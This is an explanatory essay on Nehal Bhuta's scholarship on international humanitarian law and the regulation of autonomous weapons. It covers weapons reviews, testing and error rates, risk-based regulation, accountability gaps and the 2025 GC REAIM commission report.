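# Nehal Bhuta on international law and the regulation of autonomous weapons

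## Bhuta's career, the rules of war and his wider work

Nehal Bhuta holds the Chair of Public International Law at the University of Edinburgh. Outside his field, he is best known for his work on autonomous weapons systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states have never agreed on a definition. Bhuta argues that a ban would not work and that governments should instead control such weapons through rules on how militaries design, test and authorise them.

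Lawyers and governments have turned to Bhuta on autonomous weapons for about a decade. He was lead editor of *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Law, Ethics, Policy* (2016) and later sat on a commission on military AI that the Dutch government set up. He was also one of nine people whom the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2025), thanked for commenting on its report on autonomous weapons and on AI that supports military decisions.

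Bhuta worked in human rights before he became an academic. According to his staff profile, Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta*, he worked for Human Rights Watch and for the International Center for Transitional Justice, which advises societies on how to deal with the crimes of a past war or dictatorship. He taught at the University of Toronto's law faculty and at the New School for Social Research in New York, then held the chair of public international law at the European University Institute in Florence. Edinburgh Law School (2018) announced his appointment that October. The announcement mentioned autonomous weapons but gave more space to his interest in the habit of turning local political order into "a problem for experts to manage".

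### The law that governs a strike

Bhuta's case for regulation builds on international humanitarian law, the law on how parties may fight a war, which is much older than autonomous weapons. It comes mainly from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols, and much of it binds all sides as custom, whatever they have signed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) sets out how these rules apply to autonomous weapons. The rules are easier to explain with an ordinary strike first. Suppose a commander learns that the enemy keeps rockets in a truck beside a bakery, and wants to destroy it with a missile.

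The commander must first apply the rule of distinction, which requires directing attacks only at military targets and never at civilians. The truck is a military target while it carries rockets, but the bakery, the baker and the customers are not. Civilians lose their protection only if they take a direct part in the fighting, and only for as long as they do. Selling bread to the crew does not count as taking a direct part, but a baker who helped to fire the rockets would be a lawful target while doing so.

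An attack on a lawful target can be legal even if it kills civilians nearby. Under the rule of proportionality, it is unlawful if the civilian harm that the attacker should expect is excessive compared with the expected "concrete and direct military advantage". Both are forecasts. A strike that kills a night baker may still have been lawful if the commander had good reason to think the bakery was empty at three in the morning. If forty people were queuing outside, the strike may have been unlawful even though none of them was hurt. No treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so someone has to judge.

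The rule on precautions in attack requires the commander to do everything feasible to check that the truck really holds rockets, to pick a weapon and a moment that keep civilian harm low (a smaller warhead, an empty street), and to call the strike off if a school bus pulls up. These steps take time. Human Rights Watch, Bhuta's former employer, warns in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that armed forces now use AI to plan and carry out attacks at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions impossible. It argues that a force that deliberately shortens its own checking time cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

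Lawyers should also have looked at the missile itself, long before anyone found the truck. In a weapons review, a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful before using it. Boulanin and colleagues list four things that make a weapon unlawful in itself:

- a specific treaty already bans it, as with chemical weapons or blinding lasers;
- it causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering;
- it is indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it at a particular military target or limit its effects as the law requires;
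- its users intend or should expect widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

The third item causes most of the difficulty for autonomous weapons. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using a weapon would most likely be unlawful if its users cannot sufficiently foresee how it will behave. But Human Rights Watch points out that formal methods and simulations can only partly test AI systems, which matters a good deal to anyone who, like Bhuta, wants to rely on testing.

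If the missile hits the bakery, the state's responsibility and any individual's criminal guilt are separate legal questions. A state is responsible for breaches by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, whether or not anyone in the chain of command meant harm. Criminal guilt is personal, and for the war crime of attacking civilians it generally depends on what the accused knew and intended. If nobody checked week-old coordinates and the truck had left days before, the state may well have breached its duty to take precautions, while no individual is guilty of a war crime.

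Instead of the missile, the commander could send out an autonomous weapon at dawn to hunt for rocket trucks across a whole district. Its software compares sensor readings with a stored profile of the target. The commander need not know which truck it will hit, or when or where, and so has to weigh the civilian harm hours in advance, for a street they may not have thought of. Boulanin and colleagues find that humanitarian law does not settle in general how much human involvement an attack needs. Much of the diplomatic argument is over which of two readings of the law to adopt. On one, a military may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the other, the law also requires human beings to make certain judgements themselves.

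States have debated autonomous weapons mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981. Its separate protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The discussions began in 2014, and supporters of a ban have asked the treaty's members to add a protocol on autonomous weapons.

### When a score replaces a judgement

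Before the book on weapons, Bhuta wrote about a different tool of government, the index that scores how fragile states are. Bhuta (2012), in *Governmentalizing Sovereignty*, examined one built by USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency. He found the measurement unsatisfactory but argued that creating such tools still has powerful consequences. A companion working paper, *Measuring Stateness, Ranking Political Orders* (Bhuta, 2012), examines in detail how the USAID index and a better-known rival work, the rival being the Failed States Index of the Fund for Peace, a US think tank.

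USAID started from a 2004 strategy paper that tied a state's strength to how effective and how legitimate its institutions are. The agency split both effectiveness and legitimacy into political, economic, social and security parts, which made eight categories. Legitimacy can't be observed directly, so USAID measured the categories with 33 indicators from existing datasets. For political effectiveness, for instance, it used a World Bank figure that combines many surveys of how people rate public services. The agency then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to weight the indicators and combine them into one score for effectiveness and one for legitimacy. The fragility score was the average of the two, rescaled so that the mean for all countries was zero. A positive score meant a country was more fragile than average. From 2006 the agency ranked about 160 countries this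 way every year and circulated the list inside the US government without publishing it.

Bhuta argued that USAID looked for good data that it could plausibly connect with legitimacy or effectiveness, and then treated the data as if they were legitimacy and effectiveness. An official who reads a single fragility score also cannot see the doubts about the figures behind it. For example, Bhuta cites the political scientist James Fearon's worry that coders who know a country has had an ethnic war may therefore be more inclined to rate its minorities as victims of discrimination.

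Combining the scores is also a problem, because any rule for doing so implies a theory of how the parts relate. Following the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen, Bhuta notes that one should add two scores if both qualities count equally, multiply them if both are necessary, and take the higher one if either is enough. For example, if one invented state scores 8 out of ten for effectiveness and 2 for legitimacy, and another scores 5 for both, adding the scores ties the states at 10. Multiplying them puts the second state ahead by 25 to 16, and taking the higher score puts the first ahead by 8 to 5. Bhuta reports that USAID's background paper on measurement did not discuss this problem.

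The Fund for Peace used a different and more opaque method. Its patented software searched news reports and other documents for material on twelve indicators, such as refugee movements or group grievance, and divided the number of hits by the number of documents. A country's own worst result since 1960 set the top of its scale, so Rwanda in 1994 would be a 10 for group grievance in Rwanda. An in-house analyst then compared the software's number with a personal view of the country, and the two had to be reconciled, but Bhuta could not establish how. The organisation had fifteen analysts for 177 countries. It had stopped using outside country experts because, a staff member told him, they were not "socialized" into the index's methods. Because each country's scale depended on its own worst year, the scores were a poor basis for the ranking of countries that the magazine *Foreign Policy* printed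 every year.

In 2010 the two indexes shared four of their five most fragile countries: Somalia, Chad, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Bhuta thought this overlap might well not mean that the indexes corroborated each other, since a definition modelled on extreme cases will always fit those cases and may fit the countries in the middle badly.

Bhuta was more interested in why officials wanted such poor numbers than in producing better ones. Part of his answer is that a single number is easy to put in a table or on a map, where red and orange mark the fragile countries and green and blue the stable ones, and the reader sees danger before learning anything about the place. The numbers, he wrote, "stand in for a judgment about a complex social reality". They also rely on a standard that few readers notice, a model of the state that Max Weber abstracted from European history as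 a descriptive tool. Bhuta argued that this model has become a norm in the literature on fragility, where any departure from it counts as weakness. He gave the example of *Foreign Policy*'s 2010 issue, which set the ranking beside an article by the economist Paul Collier on what causes state failure, although the index had tested none of Collier's claims.

Bhuta's criticism of the indexes' method is detailed and hard to answer, and he based some of it on interviews and correspondence with people who worked on them. He has less evidence for his claims about the indexes' influence. *Measuring Stateness* does not trace how a score affected any particular decision about aid or security, so a sceptic could reply that officials look at the coloured map and then decide on other grounds.

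### Self-defence without an end

Bhuta's work on targeted killing is closer to the subject of weapons. He wrote "Dangerous Proportions: Means and Ends in Non-Finite War" (2021) with Rebecca Mignot-Mahdavi, then a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague. The chapter appeared in a volume in honour of Philip Alston, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings. It discusses a different kind of proportionality from the rule that protects civilians near a military target.

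That rule belongs to humanitarian law, and a commander applies it to each attack separately. A different rule with the same name belongs to the law on when a state may use force at all. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other but preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on this right must keep its response as a whole in proportion. If the rockets from the truck had crossed a border and hit a town, the injured state could destroy the launchers and drive the attackers back, but it could not occupy its neighbour for twenty years, even if no strike in that time harmed a civilian. A state entitled to defend itself still breaks humanitarian law if it kills forty people in a bread queue to destroy one truck.

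After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States developed a wider account of self-defence, which gained influence in Britain, Australia and France. In *From Brownlie to Brandom*, their own summary of the chapter, Bhuta and Mignot-Mahdavi (2021) reduce it to three linked claims. An armed group can itself commit an armed attack that triggers the right of self-defence. The victim may then use force on the territory of a state that does not control the group but has been unwilling or unable to stop it. The force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat from the group and its members. This account would understandably appeal to a government under attack from a group that the host state cannot police.

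Bhuta and Mignot-Mahdavi see the problem in the third claim. Proportionality was once measured against an identified attack that the defender had to halt and repel. In the wider account, the threat can be one man at one moment and the group's general hostility and capacity to go on fighting at another. They compare this shifting threat to a concertina. They argue that nobody can properly carry out the test without an identified attack, so the requirement has changed in nature as well as scope and now "hardly regulates conduct". The Asser Institute's *A vaguely defined licence to kill* (2021) makes a similar point, quoting the writer Emile Simpson's view that this version of self-defence, when used against a global network, is "a recipe for a forever war".

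The narrow reading has a history too, and Bhuta and Mignot-Mahdavi do not argue that the law was once clear and that Washington then broke it. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie set out the narrow reading in 1963, and newly independent states, which had good reason to fear intervention, pressed for similar limits at the UN in the same decade. Brownlie's version assumed two states facing each other as equals. Bhuta and Mignot-Mahdavi think proportionality stops being an effective limit when one side is a state and the other a band of outlaws. For their general theory, they draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a concept gets its content from the history of how people apply it.

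Their position is slightly awkward because they say the wider account is not current law, and clearly find it troubling, but also say their theory cannot show which reading is right. The theory explains well how the rule loosened, but it gives opponents of drone strikes less help in arguing that the rule should be tightened again.

The technology in question is the drone rather than the autonomous weapon, but the distinction between the two kinds of proportionality limits what any regulation of weapons can achieve, including Bhuta's own proposals. A thoroughly tested autonomous weapon could comply with humanitarian law on every sortie even if the campaign itself was not justified by a right of self-defence.

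### Research on algorithms and decisions

Bhuta's largest current project studies how people make decisions with the help of machines. In April 2025 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, awarded up to £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life at Durham University, led by the political geographer Louise Amoore. Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta to lead research cluster in £10 million Leverhulme Centre* (2025) reports that he leads a research cluster on "decisions", for which he is to recruit postdoctoral fellows and doctoral students. He also leads Edinburgh's side of the collaboration, which includes York, Amsterdam and Duke universities. The centre opened in October 2025. Durham University's *International research centre launches to explore impact of AI and algorithms* (2025) lists military targeting among the high-stakes decisions that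 the Edinburgh team will study.

Questions about human judgement also arise when weapons are not autonomous. Suppose software had picked out the truck beside the bakery and the commander had only approved the strike. In law a person made the decision, but it is less clear how much of the judgement was that person's. Human Rights Watch lists automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, among the ways AI can weaken the human judgement that the law depends on.

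Apart from his work on weapons, Bhuta appears to have published little on AI, whether on algorithmic governance, public law or human rights. His papers on fragility indexes are studies of government statistics from around 2010, and he did not offer them as a theory of algorithms. From 2019 to 2022 he ran a project called *Artificial Intelligence and the International Rule of law* with £49,900 from the Carnegie Trust for the Universities of Scotland, but its entry in the University of Edinburgh's research database lists no publications. He was also a co-investigator on two projects under the philosopher Shannon Vallor, both of which ended in November 2025. University databases are often incomplete, so there may be more work than they show.

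## The 2016 book and its case for regulating risk

*Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the book behind Bhuta's reputation in this field, began as a workshop at the European University Institute, outside Florence, where he was then teaching. The workshop was held on 24 and 25 April 2014, with core funding from the Thyssen Foundation, a German research funder. Bhuta, Beck and colleagues published the fifteen-chapter book in 2016.

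The five editors were all lawyers, but many of the contributors came from other fields. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wrote about human supervision of weapons. The philosophers Dieter Birnbacher and Guglielmo Tamburrini wrote about human dignity and the case for a ban. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the sociologist Jutta Weber wrote about what autonomy means for people and for machines. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, opened the volume. The contributors did not reach a common position, and two of the legal chapters contradict each other on whether an autonomous weapon could ever be lawful.

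### Unlawful, or a matter for procurement

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful. They were dissatisfied with the usual debate, in which one side judges the weapons by their results and the other rejects them on principle. Eliav Lieblich explained why to the CCW's meeting of experts in Geneva that April. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, Lieblich (2016) argues that if people object that the machines will make mistakes, others can always reply that a better machine is coming. He says that people who object on principle have to prefer more deaths caused by humans to fewer caused by machines, and that they appeal to ideas such as due process without showing that these apply in war.

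Lieblich and Benvenisti try to supply that missing step. In most wars now, a state fights an armed group, often in a place with no working government. They argue that the attacking state in such a war is exercising executive power over individuals, much as a ministry does at home, and should follow the basic rules of administrative law. One of those rules forbids officials to bind themselves in advance to a particular decision. For instance, a British minister who awards grants may have a policy but must still be willing to listen to an applicant with something new to say.

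Humanitarian law already requires attackers to take "constant care" to spare civilians. Lieblich reads this as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing. In his view, an autonomous weapon cannot do this because its programmers fixed its responses beforehand. The people it may kill get no individual consideration, and fixed responses work badly in something as changeable as war.

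Lieblich rejects the reply that the programmers, or the commander who sends the weapon out, have already exercised discretion. His complaint is that the programmers do so too early. He thinks a weapon whose actions a commander could foresee exactly must be too simple to follow the law, and one the commander could adjust up to the last minute may not be autonomous. He also doesn't accept that the machine could simply stop in hard cases, since recognising a hard case takes discretion too.

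One weak point in the argument is its picture of soldiers. Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, replies that the whole purpose of an order is to spare soldiers from weighing everything up themselves, and that they must refuse only manifestly unlawful orders. Bassok sees the real difference between soldiers and autonomous weapons in human emotion, which can make a soldier recoil from an order that lawyers have cleared. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes a related argument, that the law permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not oblige them to, so it matters that a human can hold fire. Lieblich's description of the technology also fits a program with fixed rules better than one that adapts through machine learning, though he allowed for this by limiting his conclusion to weapons that lack "true discretion".

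Geoffrey Corn (2016), a US law professor, also starts from the soldier in *Autonomous weapons systems*, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He says that soldiers are autonomous weapons. Nobody can guarantee that they will obey the law, but armies may use them because training and command create enough confidence that they will. Corn would accept a machine if there were at least as much confidence that it would obey the law.

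Corn compares anti-personnel landmines with the Phalanx, a system that defends warships against missiles. Neither can tell a soldier from a civilian. Many states have banned the landmines, which go off under whoever steps on them, but the Phalanx has caused no comparable outcry. Corn's explanation is that anything flying low and very fast at a warship is almost certainly a missile, so the Phalanx hardly ever needs to tell soldiers from civilians.

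With ordinary weapons, the person who decides when and where to fire does the most to keep the attack lawful. Corn thinks that with a truly autonomous weapon, most of this work happens earlier, during development and purchase. He compares a commander who receives such a weapon to an officer who is sent a recruit straight from basic training, though the recruit, unlike the weapon, will pick up the unit's habits. He therefore wants armed forces to define precisely what each weapon is for, set national standards stricter than those for a new soldier, and have it reviewed by lawyers who understand the software. If the weapon then broke the law in a way a proper review would have foreseen, he would hold the official who approved it criminally responsible. Corn concedes that the present doctrine of command responsibility does not extend that far.

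His confidence in testing is harder to accept. He writes, without offering evidence, that experts should be able to "debug" a weapon's AI to a degree of certainty well beyond what is possible with people. Human Rights Watch's point that tests cover AI systems only in part weakens this claim. But he also says that nobody may field a weapon that can't be validated. Applied strictly, that rule could keep many autonomous weapons out of service for years without a new treaty.

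Corn and Lieblich both think that with autonomous weapons, the commander in the field loses influence over the decision to fire, and the important choices are made earlier. Lieblich concludes that this makes the weapons unlawful, while Corn wants the legal controls to move to the earlier stage too. Bhuta's own chapter is about what the law requires at that stage.

### The trouble with imagining a perfect weapon

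Bhuta co-wrote two chapters of the book. In the concluding chapter, *Present futures*, Bhuta, Beck and Geiß (2016) discuss what it means to argue about a weapon that does not exist yet. They write that people have to picture an uncertain future to debate it, and that these pictures affect what others do now by making some futures look attractive and others frightening. They borrow from the historian Jenny Andersson, who described the futurology of the 1960s as a kind of "world-making", and quote a warning that visions of the future can draw attention away from other possibilities. They also think that any argument about the future of machines is partly about what is distinctively human. For this they draw on Hannah Arendt, who saw violence as an instrument that technology can improve but that still serves human ends.

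Whether autonomous weapons were still in the future when the workshop met depends on the definition. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming 2025), an article built around an interview with Bhuta, gives the example of the Mark 24 Fido, a 1943 American torpedo that used microphones to home in on submarines. Corn calls the landmine "quintessentially autonomous". If these count, autonomous weapons were already decades old by then.

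Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos, then a doctoral researcher at the same institute, begin *Autonomy and uncertainty* (2016) with this confusion. They report that even computer scientists have no settled meaning for autonomy, and that military experts, computer scientists and humanitarian lawyers used substantially different definitions at a then-recent CCW meeting. They attribute this partly to loose wording and partly to strategy, since a definition affects which weapons a ban would cover and states choose one with their negotiating position in mind. The uncertainty has lasted, and Prem, in *Anticipatory norm building*, uses it to explain the deadlock in the CCW talks, where people are unsure what kind of threat these weapons pose and how serious it is.

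Bhuta and Pantazopoulos object most to defining an autonomous weapon as one that finds, tracks and fires at targets without human intervention while complying with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. They call this "a fantastic ideal type". If the weapon obeys the law by definition, they argue, the only question left is whether killing by machine offends human dignity, and they expect states, ethicists and lawyers to disagree reasonably about that.

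The definition also leaves lawyers with little to do, because every question about legality becomes a question about what the technology can achieve. The lawyer can only answer, "If what the programmers and engineers claim is true, then …". Suppose a manufacturer promises that its weapon will recognise the rocket truck beside the bakery and call off the attack if a queue forms. A lawyer who accepts the promise has to approve the weapon. A more useful lawyer would ask which trucks the engineers tested it on, whether the tests included streets with bakeries, who checked the results and who signed the authorisation.

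Bhuta and Pantazopoulos want the law to deal with those earlier matters first. They ask whether international law, and humanitarian law in particular, sets any standards or procedures for how states design, test and verify autonomous weapons and authorise their use. They consider the question "urgently in need of legal analysis" and think that studying it might expose deeper legal problems than the argument over dignity has.

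Lieblich had also noticed that one can defeat almost any practical objection by imagining a better machine. He and Benvenisti therefore looked for an objection that would hold even if the machine produced good results. Bhuta and Pantazopoulos set aside the ideal machine and ask about the one that somebody has to build and approve. This seems more practical, but it doesn't answer people who think a machine should never decide to kill, however well tested it is.

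Treaty law has a rule for this earlier stage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a weapons review "in the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers every new weapon, which is a considerable advantage because there is no agreed definition of autonomy and a state could otherwise escape review by arguing that its weapon isn't autonomous.

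But Article 36 does not specify how to carry out a review, what tests to run or how reliable a weapon has to be. Corn adds that very few states have a robust review programme. The British non-profit Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, counted six states that had outlined their procedures during the UN discussions. It also reported that campaigners and a few governments doubted whether better national reviews were the best approach at that stage.

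Legal reviews of weapons have traditionally concentrated on whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, and left the rules on choosing targets to the commander. That division makes less sense when the weapon chooses the target. A later Brill Nijhoff book, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, proposes that reviewers also consider the targeting rules wherever the weapon's autonomous functions make them relevant.

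### Why a good test result can mislead

A calculation, which is not Bhuta's, illustrates why the details of testing matter so much. Suppose an autonomous weapon has a recogniser, software that flags military vehicles for attack. In trials, it detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. An army sends the weapon to two districts, each with 1,000 vehicles. The first is a town with 10 military vehicles, and the second is close to the front and has 300.

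| | Town | Near the front |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles present | 10 | 300 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 990 | 700 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 9.5 | 285 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 19.8 | 14 |
| Civilian share of all flagged | 68% | 5% |

About two thirds of the vehicles that the weapon would attack in the town are civilian, compared with about one in twenty near the front. The software and its error rates are the same in both places, but there are more civilian vehicles in the town, so even a small error rate produces more mistakes than correct hits there.

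The weapon flags similar numbers of civilian vehicles in the two places, about 20 and 14, and a civilian driver is equally likely to be flagged by mistake in either. But it flags 285 military vehicles near the front and fewer than ten in the town. An army could at least try to defend using the weapon near the front. In the town, it should expect the weapon to hit civilians more often than soldiers.

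Better software could bring the civilian share in the town down to 5%, but only if the recogniser wrongly flagged no more than about one civilian vehicle in 2,000, forty times fewer than before. Testers would need to show it roughly 6,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was that low. Those vehicles would also have to resemble the ones in the town, because a recogniser trained on European lorries may do worse with overloaded pick-ups. An enemy who understands how the recogniser works can also hide rockets in a bread van.

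An approval that gives only the error rates is therefore close to useless. The testers have to know where the army will use the weapon, and the authorisation has to limit it to similar places. Corn makes the same point about the Phalanx, without numbers. It also supports Bhuta and Pantazopoulos's treatment of authorisation as a legal question alongside design and testing. The practical difficulty is that nobody may know how many military vehicles are in a district until the weapon is about to go there, and the number can change within hours.

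### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even with perfect figures, someone has to decide whether 5% is low enough. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues cite Bhuta and Pantazopoulos among the writers who treat regulating these weapons as risk management. They object that there is no agreed method for assessing the risks, and propose one adapted from the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science.

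It divides risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In the recogniser's case, the hazard would include the error rate and the size of the warhead. Exposure would cover the people and things within reach, such as the 990 civilian vehicles. Vulnerability would cover whatever makes harm worse for them, such as dependence on medical equipment or a lack of money to leave. Response means the measures that reduce the danger, such as a remote off switch or a software limit on where the weapon may operate (a geofence). Blanchard and colleagues also count outside pressures, such as politicians who rush a weapon into service before it is fully tested, and the risk that strict rules will keep out a weapon that would have spared civilians.

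The next step is to place each risk in a grid according to how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The grid has five levels of each and sorts risks into negligible, low, high and extreme. Blanchard and colleagues present it as a starting point, and its lowest band of likelihood seems too wide. That band runs from zero to 0.20 on a scale where 1 is certain, so a weapon with a 15% chance of causing "serious" harm would count as a negligible risk, and one with the same chance of causing "major" harm as a low risk.

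They do have a good answer to a common fault of such grids, which present guesses and measurements in the same way. Following the risk analyst Terje Aven, they would grade the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak. A low probability based on weak knowledge could then be treated as seriously as a higher one based on strong knowledge. If the army had tested the recogniser only on a few hundred vehicles at a training ground, its 2% estimate would rest on weak knowledge when applied to a foreign town, and the risk rating would have to rise.

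A risk grid could still hide the uncertainty in its figures, as Bhuta found fragility scores did. A procurement office under pressure would have a strong incentive to look only at the final colour rating.

Blanchard and colleagues accept that no calculation can set the limit by itself. The limit also depends on what they call risk appetite, the amount of risk a community will accept for the sake of its aims. To make the trade-off explicit they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

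W = (interference × weight of the principle) ÷ (importance × weight of the competing interest)

Interference is how much the weapon would damage a principle such as distinction. Importance is how much its use would serve a competing interest, such as national security. The two weights are how much the community values the principle and the interest in general. A high result favours protecting the principle. With equal weights, an interference of 4 and an importance of 2 give 2, which favours protecting the principle. If a government insists that the importance is 16, the result falls to 0.25, which favours using the weapon. These numbers are invented. Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply any, partly because people could see them as arbitrary.

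The formula also fits humanitarian law badly. National security in general does not count under the proportionality rule, and the rule of distinction does not allow this kind of trade-off. Blanchard and colleagues say that a low result never eliminates the principle, but they describe what happens to it as a "sacrifice", which is more than the law permits. Their method would be safer for choosing among weapons and uses that already meet the legal rules.

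They leave the final decision to a forum that would include armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations. They admit that the relevant community is harder to define internationally than within one country. A government that licenses a chemical plant answers, at least at elections, to the people who live beside it, but the drivers in the town have no vote in the country that sends the recogniser. For now, that country carries out its own weapons review and so decides how much risk is acceptable for the drivers.

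## The 2025 commission report and the question of who is responsible

Bhuta thinks autonomous weapons are dangerous partly because many people are involved before one attacks anything. In his interview with Nic Fleming, which *Nature* published in October 2025, he described how responsibility spreads across developers, officials and operators until nobody can identify who should answer for the harm. Lawyers use the term "accountability gap" for cases where a weapon causes unlawful harm and no court could properly hold any individual responsible.

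Bhuta also said that automation bias makes the problem worse. Under criminal law, an officer who sincerely trusted a wrong label on a screen has a better defence than one who doubted it and fired anyway. Uncritical trust in a machine therefore makes wrongful attacks more likely and also makes it harder to convict anyone for them.

### Five people and a bread van

Suppose an army uses a weapon with the recogniser from the earlier calculation in the town, and the weapon kills the driver of a bread van after the recogniser mistakes the van for a military vehicle. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, a war crime normally requires intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. Knowing only that it might happen is generally not enough.

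The developer trained the software mainly on European lorries and never thought about bread vans. Since the developer attacked nobody, a prosecutor would have to prove complicity, which under the Rome Statute means helping "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only knowledge that the help would assist a crime, but a developer who simply hoped the product worked meets neither test.

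The tester tried the recogniser on a few hundred vehicles at a training ground and passed it. That was careless, but carelessness of this kind is not a war crime. Even a tester who faked the results to meet a deadline would more likely have committed fraud under national law than a war crime.

The official who authorised the weapon signed because the file looked complete. Corn's proposal to prosecute such officials would need a change in the law.

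The commander is the most likely defendant, and the case may depend on what was in the file. If the file included a warning that about two thirds of the vehicles the weapon attacked in the town would be civilian, and the commander sent it anyway, civilian deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor would have a serious case, though the defence could still argue that the commander had aimed only at the military vehicles. If the file gave only the 2% error rate, the commander can truthfully say that they expected the weapon to hit soldiers.

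The operator who launched it probably knew less than the commander and was following an order that was not obviously unlawful.

Command responsibility makes commanders liable for crimes by people under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is attractive here because "should have known" is a much lower bar than intent. But the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), on which Bhuta sat, warns against stretching it to cover machines. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the commission's report, explains that the doctrine rests on one human being's authority over another. The recogniser cannot commit a crime, and if none of the commander's subordinates committed one either, there was nothing to prevent or punish.

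Courts could narrow the gap by requiring less than intent. The Yugoslavia tribunal did this when it convicted a general over the siege of Sarajevo, holding that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Under that standard, a commander who knew that nobody had tested the recogniser in a town might be guilty. A negligence standard could also cover the tester and the official, but it would make people war criminals for doing their jobs badly.

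The state has fewer ways to avoid responsibility. GC REAIM notes that the state remains responsible for the acts of its forces even when an autonomous system carried out the decision. If the attack broke the law, the state must stop the breach, give assurances against a repeat where the circumstances call for them, and make reparation. For the driver's death, reparation would mostly mean compensation and perhaps an official apology. But if the army took every feasible precaution and the recogniser still failed, the death may count as a lawful accident, and international law would then give the family no claim to reparation. Even after a clear breach, the family usually depends on its own government to press the claim, and few international courts can hear it unless the other state has accepted their jurisdiction.

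### Bhuta's part in the commission

The Dutch foreign ministry launched GC REAIM at a 2023 summit in The Hague and appointed Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, to chair it. He and 17 other commissioners took sole responsibility for the report's conclusions. The commissioners began with different views. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell had both published articles in favour of banning autonomous weapons, and the report's footnotes cite both. Another commissioner, the political scientist Michael Horowitz, had worked at the Pentagon.

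Bhuta was one of three international lawyers on the commission. In Edinburgh Law School's *Professor Nehal Bhuta joins the Netherlands’ Global Commission on Responsible AI* (2024), he called existing law on the use of force, the conduct of hostilities and human rights "indispensable frameworks" for military AI, but acknowledged that the technology might pose new challenges to the law.

In March 2025 Bhuta convened a two-day workshop in Edinburgh with support from the British Foreign Office. According to Edinburgh Law School (2025), more than twenty experts discussed drafts of twenty policy notes meant to inform the commission's report. Automation bias and accountability were among the main themes. He said afterwards that the discussions and notes would have "a lasting impact" on the report.

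The report also lists Bhuta among eight commissioners who facilitated or co-facilitated its workstreams. It credits them and a drafting committee of five with a central role in shaping its structure and content. Bhuta was not on the drafting committee. He clearly had influence, but there is no good basis for attributing any particular sentence to him.

### Deciding who answers before anyone is hurt

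GC REAIM call their approach "responsibility by design". They accept that many people share responsibility for a complex military system, and do not try to find one person to carry all of it. They want armed forces to map everyone's role formally, from the system's first plans to its retirement, so that responsibility does not become diffuse. Armed forces should also keep audit trails covering the training and test data, the settings, software patches, outputs and points at which a person intervened. Incident reports would record malfunctions and unexpected behaviour.

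With such records, investigators of the bread van attack could learn that the tester never left the training ground, that the official knew this and signed anyway, and that nobody told the commander. These findings would not make any of the three a war criminal, but the official could lose their job or face charges under national law, and the driver's government would have better evidence that the army had not taken feasible precautions. Good records can also make a criminal case possible, because a commander who received the warning about the town cannot later claim not to have known about it.

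The advice on testing is close to what Bhuta had written about since 2016. The commissioners want armed forces to test AI as rigorously as other safety-critical systems, and to repeat the tests more often if a system keeps learning in use. They also want the military to record the intended use in each operational setting before deployment, which would help to stop someone using a recogniser in the town when it was approved for the front line. They think the weapons reviews that Article 36 requires may not be enough now that companies develop so much of the technology, so they also want states to use procurement contracts to make companies show early on how they have reduced the risks.

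Bhuta and Pantazopoulos had asked whether international law already sets standards for design, testing and authorisation. GC REAIM give a partial answer. They say that states have a duty of due diligence, meaning a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, which obliges them to build robust procedures for testing military AI. The duty becomes more demanding as risks change and experts agree on better methods. This argument is useful because it means a state could breach international law by testing badly, even without a new treaty. But it is so general that a government could accept all of it and still disagree about whether 600 or 6,000 test vehicles are enough.

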